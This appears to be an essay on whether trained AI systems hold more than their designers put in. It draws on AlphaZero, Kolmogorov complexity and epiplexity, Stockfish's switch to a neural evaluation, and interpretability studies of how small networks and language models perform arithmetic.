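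- *Foreseen*: somebody knew before the run what the result would be.
- *Intended*: somebody wanted that particular result.
- *Supplied as information*: the inputs contain at least as much information as the result, on some exact measure.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), is a good system to try them on. Earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that people had typed in. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, had human-designed measures for piece value, king safety, pawn structure and much else. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no games played by humans.

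Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), describe how it learned. A neural network takes a position and returns two things: a list **p** of probabilities for the possible moves, and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result of the game. A search program then explores continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly, and produces an improved list of move probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The rules give the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce

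*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large parameters. The updated network then plays the next games. The parameters start out random, so the first games are nonsense. After 700,000 training steps, which took about nine hours for chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

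The code, the rules and the random numbers entail everything in the trained network, although thousands of chips played games in parallel, so repeating the training exactly would also require a record of the order in which the games arrived. If "put in" means entailed, premise 3 is true of AlphaZero and of any other program. In the same sense, Euclid put every theorem of his geometry into his axioms.

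The builders foresaw some of the result. Independent training runs all reached about the same strength, so after the first run they could predict how strong the next player would be. A chess historian might also have guessed which openings AlphaZero would play, because it came to play the common human ones without having seen them. In shogi, though, it often played one of the two most common human openings and rarely the other. Some of what it learned seems to have been unknown to anyone. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for patterns found in AlphaZero's chess games but not in human ones. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied examples, and all four then did better than before. Four players is a very small sample, and practice may explain part of the improvement. But if grandmasters could learn from these patterns, the programmers are unlikely to have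 foreseen them.

DeepMind's team intended AlphaZero to win but had no particular moves in mind. Similarly, a police chief who sends out a detective intends to learn the murderer's name but doesn't supply it. The team did intend whatever moves would win, but that doesn't settle where the moves came from.

The last reading requires a count of what people supplied, which includes the search, the objective and the architecture as well as the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, explains that this type of network suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point of the board. It suits chess less well because, for instance, a pawn may move two squares only from its starting row. Yet the team used the same architecture and nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. The resulting networks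 are not interchangeable, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. So the networks differ mainly because the rules differ, and the rules of each game fit on a few pages.

### Counting the bits

The standard measure of the information in a single object, such as a file, is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string of bits *x*, this is *K*(*x*), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low *K*, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a *K* of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of a million bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, because a program can include an interpreter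 for another language. No method can calculate *K* for every string, but the length of any program that prints *x* is an upper limit on *K*(*x*).

This is enough to turn premise 3 into a theorem. Take the shortest program that prints the training code, the shortest that prints the data and the shortest that prints the random seed (the starting value for the random numbers). Join the three end to end, and put a fixed routine in front that runs each of them, then runs the training code on the data with that seed, and prints the parameters that result. (Each of the three programs marks its own end, so the routine can tell them apart.) The whole thing is a program that prints the parameters. The shortest program that does so cannot be longer, and therefore

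*K*(parameters) ≤ *K*(code) + *K*(data) + *K*(seed) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the fixed routine. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general form, *K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*, in which *f* is any exact procedure and *x* is whatever it works on.

So training cannot increase information in this sense. But the theorem supports premise 3, that people put everything in, only if people also wrote the data. The data may be photographs, temperature readings or DNA sequences, which nobody wrote. Someone who points a camera at a street chooses what to record, but the street determines most of what is in the picture.

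People wrote most of the text used to train language models. As a rough comparison of sizes, a training script of 10 kilobytes holds at most 10,000 × 8 = 80,000 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits, which is 1.4 million times as much. We can't conclude from this ratio alone that all but a millionth of the model came from the text.

But a large file can have a small *K*. Before training, the same 14-gigabyte file holds random starting values. JAX, a widely used software library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A few lines of code and a seed of, say, 64 bits can therefore produce the entire untrained model, so its *K* is tiny. File size alone doesn't rule out that the trained model's *K* is nearly as small.

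In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings to find out how much a model had taken from its data. A program made each string by picking 64 tokens independently from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The researchers measured how much a model had stored by calculating how many fewer bits they would need to record the strings if they used its predictions.

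The amount stored rose with the number of strings and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for instance, stored at most about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Across all model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra space.

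At 3.6 bits each, 7 billion parameters would hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the random-string experiment had about 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2, based on made-up facts. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8, which would mean 0.7 gigabytes. But even the lowest estimate is 70,000 times the size of the script.

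| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 64 |
| Training script of 10 kilobytes | at most 80,000 |
| One million human ratings, each a choice between two answers | at most 1,000,000 |
| What a model with 7 billion parameters can store, at 3.6 bits each | about 25,000,000,000 |
| File size of that model | 112,000,000,000 |

The row for ratings uses a limit that Turing pointed out. He wrote that if a teacher communicates only by rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. By this reckoning, a million ratings in post-training carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A real training script also relies on large software libraries, and including all the code it needs might make it a hundred times as long, which would still be only 8 million bits.

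Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes, some 2,000 times what the model could store at their rate. They also found that once a model's capacity is full, it begins to store fewer particulars and more general patterns. Measured in bits, then, most of what people contribute to a language model is text they wrote, such as recipes, court judgments and forum posts, and few of them were designing anything. Very little of the contribution is the design. A bit count doesn't measure importance, though, and changing one plus sign in the learning rule to a minus would ruin the whole model.

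AlphaZero had no such text. Suppose that its code, including the rules of chess, takes up 100 kilobytes, and that a single machine does all the training in a fixed order, however long that takes. The data term in the theorem is then zero, and the *K* of the trained network is at most about 800,000 bits, although the network takes up megabytes. The same limit holds for the untrained network, which plays at random, so under this limit the network that beat Stockfish could contain no more information than the untrained one. Finzi and colleagues say that a theory on which AlphaZero has learned next to nothing is clearly inadequate.

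### Information for an observer with limited time

The random strings in Morris and colleagues' experiment raise the same problem. The researchers generated them with a short program and a seed, so the *K* of all the millions of strings together was no more than that of the program and seed. Yet the models had to store the strings bit by bit, because they had no practical way to work out the program. Turing noticed something similar in 1950. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

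*K* counts the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. A program that needs a billion years counts the same as one that needs a second, provided they are equally long. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer who has only a limited amount of computing time, *T*. Let *X* be the data. The observer may use any program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible value of the data and finishes within the time *T*. The best program, *P*\*, is the one that minimises

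|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over the possible data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the program. If the program gave the actual data a probability of 1/8, for instance, this takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A very simple program predicts badly and makes the second term large, while a program that just contains a copy of the data makes the first term large. The two terms for the best program get names of their own:

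*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*\*| is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity

*H*ₜ(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)] is its *time-bounded entropy*

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random afterwards. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns every sequence the same probability. A string of alternating 0s and 1s is low in both.

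On these definitions, computing can create information. A cryptographic random number generator might stretch a seed of 256 bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing time could try every seed, and would find only 256 bits of information in the output. To an observer with realistic computing time, the output looks like nearly a million bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist, which cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. But the generator creates only randomness, so the epiplexity of its output is close to zero because there is nothing in it for the observer to learn.

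The researchers used cellular automata to show that computing can also create structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. For each of three rules, the researchers filled a row of 64 cells at random, applied the rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

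| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Compares its left neighbour with a second value, which is "on" if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on; turns on if the two differ | High | Low |
| 54 | Switches if at least one neighbour is on, and otherwise stays as it is | Medium | High |

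Rule 15 shifts the row one place to the right and inverts it. After 48 steps the inversions have cancelled out, so apart from any effects at the edges, the final row is the first row moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing more to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing time, because the rule produces patterns that a model can gradually learn to recognise. The three rules are equally short and were applied the same number of times. Kolmogorov complexity therefore hardly distinguishes them, since a short program can always compute the last row from the first row, the eight bits of the rule and the number of steps.

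Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so the epiplexity figures are estimates. The simpler of two methods adds up, over the course of training, how far the model's prediction error is above its final level. A long, steady fall in error indicates that the model is learning a lot of structure. The more rigorous method usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute numbers. In one comparison, ordinary text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, and small photographs had the least, with over 99% of their information in unpredictable pixel details.

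The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, shows what an observer with little time might learn. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These two rules produce stable blocks, shapes that blink, "guns" that keep producing other shapes, and gliders, which move one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can say, without calculating the steps between, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will be 1,000 squares away after 4,000 steps. To predict a crowded grid this way, an observer has to know many kinds of object and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes much longer to describe than the two rules, but it greatly reduces the calculation needed.

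Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. They compare two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. A system is emergent if both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the one with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length keeps growing as the grid gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

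Something similar did happen with rule 54. One type of model had to predict the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With little computing time, the direct model did better, and it learned more of the patterns as computing time increased. Beyond a certain point, the other type suddenly did better, probably because it had found the eight-bit rule and was applying it. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply. This is unusual, since more computing time should reveal more structure in ordinary data, but it shows that the same data can contain a lot of structure for one observer and hardly any for another.

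A model can even learn a method that the program behind its data never used. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simpler case. They wrote a program that made up a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, and used the table to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. They gave a model the sequence and part of the table. The model learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols that had appeared so far, and its predictions were about as good as this strategy allows. The program had the whole table, so it never estimated anything.

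In AlphaZero's case, the data could be a large collection of chess positions, each with the move the trained player chose. One program for predicting these moves contains only the training script. It is short, but it has to repeat the whole training before it can answer, and DeepMind used 5,000 chips for nine hours just to generate the games. Another contains the trained parameters, which make it far longer, but it answers almost at once. An observer with enough time to run the first program finds very little information in the moves, while one without that time has to use something like the second and finds a great deal. There might be a third program that is both short and fast, but nobody has found one.

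Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be useless for a given task. So high epiplexity does not show that a model is right about anything. Researchers have to examine the network to find out what its parameters compute.

### What would be new to an unlimited observer

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that an observer with unlimited time could work out every move of the trained AlphaZero from the script, so nothing it played would be new to him. On this view, AlphaZero's play is new to us only because we calculate slowly, and the machine deserves no credit for it.

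The first part of the objection is correct and follows from the theorem about *K*. But premise 3 is about people, who are not unlimited observers. DeepMind's programmers had the script but still had to run it to get the play. Anyone who says they had already put the play in is assuming that whoever has a fact also has all its consequences, which is the assumption Turing criticised.

The objection would also imply that mathematicians discover nothing when they prove theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians had accepted long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. An observer with unlimited reasoning ability would have seen the proof in those axioms, but nobody concludes that Wiles discovered nothing. A sceptic could reply that Wiles understood his proof and AlphaZero understands nothing. That may be true, but it is a different objection and doesn't show that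 AlphaZero's way of playing existed before its training.

If we say that people put in whatever their code entails, then they put in many things they did not know and could not have worked out, including chess moves that none of them could have found. On that reading, premise 3 is true but does not support premise 5, because the designers' knowledge does not limit what the product contains.

A computation cannot add information about the world that is missing from its data, however long it runs. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that if *Y* is computed from data *X*, then *Y* cannot carry more information about a fact *W* than *X* does. For example, AlphaZero can work out good chess moves from the rules alone, because the rules determine which moves are good, but it could never work out from self-play who won the 1972 world championship, because the rules do not determine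 that.

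## What trained networks do in place of hand-written rules

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero judged positions by hand-written rules. Its developers have since replaced those rules with a trained network but kept the rest of the program, so their tests come close to a controlled comparison of the two methods.

### One chess engine, two ways of judging a position

Stockfish has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so the evaluation gives a number for how good the position is wherever the search stops. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, an announcement from August 2020, describes the old evaluation as a function of chess concepts, "handcrafted by experts". The developers also tuned its formulas using results from fishtest, the project's testing system,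 which plays thousands of games between two versions of the program.

The announcement introduced a neural network for the same job. This type of network, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi programs. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program redoes only part of the calculation. Contributors searched millions of positions to moderate depth and trained the network on the resulting scores. Each score reflected looking several moves ahead, but the network had to estimate it from the position alone.

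The two versions then played each other. In 60,000 games at ten seconds a side, plus a tenth of a second per move, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63%. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated *D* points above the other, the expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

so 63% corresponds to a gap of about 93 points. With twice the time and eight processor threads the gap was 89 points. The network takes longer over each position than the old formulas did. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new version at half the speed of the old one. It won anyway, so its judgements were good enough to make up for seeing far fewer positions.

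Stockfish 12, released a few weeks later, used the network by default. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers estimated the gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points, but that figure includes the effect of every other change to the program.

The old evaluation stayed in the code, frozen, for five releases. By the end it handled only positions that one side had nearly won on material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. Their note on the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, calls it "probably the best of its class". The old evaluation made up roughly a quarter of the program, and in three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting it lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo points. The project's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts it about 250 points below the network of the time, which would mean an expected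 score of 81% for the network. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 16.1, from February 2024, was the first release without any hand-written evaluation.

The developers of Stockfish 19, the current version, report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela, another chess project. People still write the search and choose the network's inputs. They added inputs showing which pieces are under threat in version 18, and inputs for pairs of pawns in version 19. But no person wrote the rule that turns these inputs into a judgement, and it outperforms the best rule people have written.

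The old evaluation had the advantage that a user could look up how much king safety, the pawns and other features each contributed to a position's score. The network doesn't divide its score into concepts that a chess player would recognise. Researchers have had more success working out what happens inside much smaller trained networks.

### A network that learned to add on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so.

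The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In a transformer, *attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each position. This one had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

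The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the unseen pairs, as a lookup table would. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. A lookup table would still have failed on those pairs, just as it would on SCAN's new commands, so by then the network must have been computing its answers.

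Nanda and colleagues found that it did so with angles. Let *p* be the modulus, and choose a whole number *k*, the frequency. The procedure goes like this:

1. Give each number *n* the angle 2π*kn*/*p*, which is a point on a circle. The network stores the cosine and the sine of this angle.
2. Combine the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*. The network does this by multiplying and adding the stored values, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar identity holds for the sine.
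3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).
4. Do the same for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, since 9 − 7 = 2. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The stored values give the same result. The cosines of the two angles are −0.22 and −0.90 and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43, so the identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. The scores for all seven possible answers, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3, are as follows.

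| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough to find the answer here, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours, 1 against 0.62. Modulo 113, with *k* = 1, the neighbours would score 0.998, so the lead almost disappears. The trained network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

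The procedure provably works, because a cosine is never more than 1 and equals 1 only if the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle for the answer *c* is *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p* turns. Since *p* is prime and *k* is smaller than *p*, this is a whole number only if *p* divides *a* + *b* − *c*, that is, only if *c* is correct.

The procedure provably solves a stated problem. That would make it an algorithm in the narrow sense, except that the definition also requires someone to have written it, and nobody did until Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered the network. Most trained models do not come this close to meeting the definition. The proof applies to the exact procedure, which the network approximates. But there are only 12,769 possible sums, so anyone can check the network on all of them.

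A formula that fits a network might still not be what the network uses, so the researchers tested it by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sine and cosine of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the output of all 433 with the formula's value, accuracy did not change, and the penalty for wrong estimates rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the penalty by 70%. When the researchers erased the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from what the neurons passed on, the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

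The sudden jump in accuracy also had a gradual cause. For about 1,400 passes the network memorised. Over the next 8,000 the cosine procedure took shape, although the test results didn't yet show it. Then the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The training algorithm included a term that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, and the cosine procedure needs smaller parameters than memorised answers do. Without this pull, or something similar, the networks never got beyond memorising. A programmer wrote that term, so a human choice contributed a good deal to the outcome, but the term favoured small parameters and contained nothing about circles.

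The task alone doesn't determine the procedure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work in which networks without attention learned to add by a method that does not rely on these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in quite a different kind of network, an image generator that had to produce a picture of the answer.

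### How language models do sums

A network trained only on addition may find a neat procedure for it. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and several groups of researchers have investigated whether it learns an equally neat procedure.

Anthropic's researchers studied how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "36+59=". Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret, so they used a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's blocks of neurons with a substitute trained to give nearly the same output. The substitute's units, called features, are easier to label. Then they traced how the features influenced one another. To label a feature, they recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated it.

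To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations side by side. The first estimated the total, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The second used only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Most people also know the sums of single digits by heart, but they don't usually combine them with a rough estimate of the total.

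When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the features. The mismatch is less strange given that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain theirs, while training separately shaped how it adds by rewarding correct next tokens. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it does arithmetic.

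The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit addition problem. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model works out the year of publication from the volume number and 1959, the year before the journal's first issue. When the researchers replaced the feature with its counterpart for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to add. These findings concern one model, studied through a substitute that only approximates it.

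In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a less tidy conclusion by examining neurons in four open models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer to "226 − 68 =" in one step.

To find the components that mattered, the researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced the activity of a single component with its activity from another sum, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if the swap shifted the model's output towards the other sum's answer. A few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where blocks of neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this *circuit* with average values, it still accounted for 96% of the model's performance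 on the sums. About 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough in each of the later layers.

Many of these neurons each follow a simple rule. One is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Suppose another responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, and makes answers ending in 8 more likely. Together, the two favour 158, 168 and 178, and neurons for other ranges and remainders can make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" (rules of thumb), which is neither a table of memorised sums nor a single procedure for subtracting.

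They tested this by switching neurons off. Without the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums to which that type applies fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. It fell less on other sums. Accuracy didn't collapse, because several types support every answer. When the researchers instead switched off neurons of all the types that applied to a given sum, they needed far fewer to make the model fail. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This model's makers had also published copies saved during training, and across these the rules of thumb accumulated gradually, with no sign of an earlier, different method.

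Later work has confirmed that a small share of the neurons does the arithmetic, but it has found more order among them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a range of models. By intervening on one group, the researchers could change one digit of the answer without changing the others.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the twelve months on a circle and might have answered by moving round it, much as the small network did with 113 numbers. The evidence comes from copying the intermediate result from one question to another. When the researchers copied it from the August question into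 an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

The model does the addition in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of a single layer, and uses the same 28 for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on its own circle. The circles have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, which suits decimal numbers, and none has 12. After the transfer from August, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 because all six circle sizes divide 100, which puts 14 and 114 at the same point on every circle.

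So a general language model uses the same kind of trigonometry as the small network that could only add, and its "heuristic" neurons are partly components of an orderly mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that circuits that work this way, whatever the subject of the question, are a reason to trust a model more broadly. But the mechanism is only part of how the model produces an answer. Llama-3.1-8B gets only 82% of the questions about months right when the interval is a year or less, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes December. When asked which month is twenty months after October, it often computes the right sum internally, 30, and then picks the wrong month. A programmer would have handled this step with one line of code that divides the sum by twelve and keeps the remainder.

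Orderly representations don't guarantee an orderly procedure either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a smaller Llama model with additional training in arithmetic. Its accuracy collapsed on numbers longer than those it had trained on, even after a change improved its internal representation of the last digit of a sum. The experiment doesn't fully establish whether the model failed to add the longer numbers or failed to read them.

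Researchers have not agreed on how models do arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026) still listed rules of thumb, matching of symbol patterns, rough and exact calculations run in parallel, and geometric representations as competing explanations. These explanations may be compatible, because the studies cover different models and describe them at different levels of detail. The studies mostly concern answers that a model gives in one step. A chatbot that writes out its working, or passes the sum to a calculator program, relies much less on these circuits.

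### Hand-written programs in the form of parameters

A program written by a person can take the form of parameters, just as learned rules do. *Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues, presents a compiler that produces such parameters. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, a programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr translates the program into the parameters of a transformer that carries it out.

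For example, a program might read a row of letters and report, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the row x, a, c, x, the output should be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program needs two operations. The first writes 1 wherever there is an "x" and 0 elsewhere, which a block of neurons can do. The second averages these numbers from the start of the row to the current position, which an attention head can do by weighting those positions equally. The compiler calculates the parameters that produce exactly this behaviour, without any training or examples.

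The same is possible on a smaller scale with the spam filter. After its first message, training had set both the weight of "lottery" and the bias to 0.5. A programmer could have typed in the same values, and the two filters would be identical.

At present an expert could usually tell a compiled transformer from a trained one. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Tracr's transformers often have more layers than they need, and their attention heads select positions in an all-or-nothing way that training does not normally produce. But the same paper describes a way to convert them into transformers whose parameters are distributed like those of trained ones, so these signs come from the compiler rather than from human authorship itself. Some researchers have worked in the opposite direction, training restricted transformers from which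 a program can extract readable code. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) explores whether a network can learn to translate compiled parameters back into RASP.

The evidence about learned rules depends on methods for reading networks, and those methods can go wrong. Researchers know in advance how a compiled transformer works, so they can use it to check whether a method finds the right explanation. A method that passes may still fail on trained networks, which are messier.

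If a person's program and a trained network can be the same kind of object, as Tracr suggests, then networks contain no special ingredient that programs lack. This supports premise 1, that every AI system is an algorithm. Premise 4 is the further claim that machine learning *is* conventional programming at one or more removes, and it depends on how someone arrived at the parameters. Tracr compiles them from a source program. Nanda and colleagues instead trained their network on sums with their answers, and their code did not contain the cosine procedure that the network learned.

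### Comparing the two kinds of rule

| Rule | Who or what formulated it | Is the right answer defined? | Usual way to fix a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block messages with "lottery" | A programmer | Only by the user's judgement | Type an exception |
| Stockfish's old evaluation | Experts, who tuned it by test games | In theory, but nobody can compute it for most positions | Change a formula and play test games |
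| Stockfish's network | Training, on inputs that people chose | As for the old evaluation | Change the inputs, data or architecture and retrain |
| Modular-addition network | Training | Yes, for every case | Retrain, or substitute the exact formula |
| Addition in a language model | Training | Yes, for every case | Retrain, or pass the sum to a calculator |
| Transformer compiled by Tracr | A programmer | Yes, if the program is what its author wanted | Edit the program and compile again |

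People specify more of some programs than of others. Experts chose the concepts in Stockfish's old evaluation, but the numbers were set partly through test games. In the new one, the numbers are set through training, but people choose many of the inputs. Language models are among the programs that people specify least. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic writes that such models "aren't programmed directly by humans", and that the strategies they learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

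Whether a task has a complete specification depends less than one might expect on whether people wrote the rules or a network learned them. Modular addition has one, even though a network learned the procedure. The old chess evaluation was written by hand, but no expert could have proved that a safe king is worth any particular fraction of a pawn, and the developers judged it by its results, as they judge the network. People often associate hand-written rules with proof and learned rules with guesswork, mostly because programmers tend to write rules for problems they can specify and train networks for the rest.

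Hand-written rules are usually easier to repair than trained networks. If the "lottery" rule blocks the wrong message, its author can find the line, change it and predict the effect. No single line produces a wrong sum in Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected to find fewer relevant neurons in the failures but found more, though their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. A repair would therefore mean adjusting many small contributions, each of which also affects other sums. The researchers concluded that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture instead of adjustments afterwards. Stockfish's developers work this way. Version 16.1 included a small second network for positions that were easily decided. It did badly in some of them, and the developers removed the whole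 network in version 19 instead of correcting its weights one by one.

The difference isn't absolute. In a large hand-written program, a change in one place can break another, which is why Stockfish's developers tested even small changes to their formulas over thousands of games. And someone who understands a network well can improve it directly. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, the network's predictions improved without retraining. But nobody understands more than fragments of a model with billions of parameters that well.

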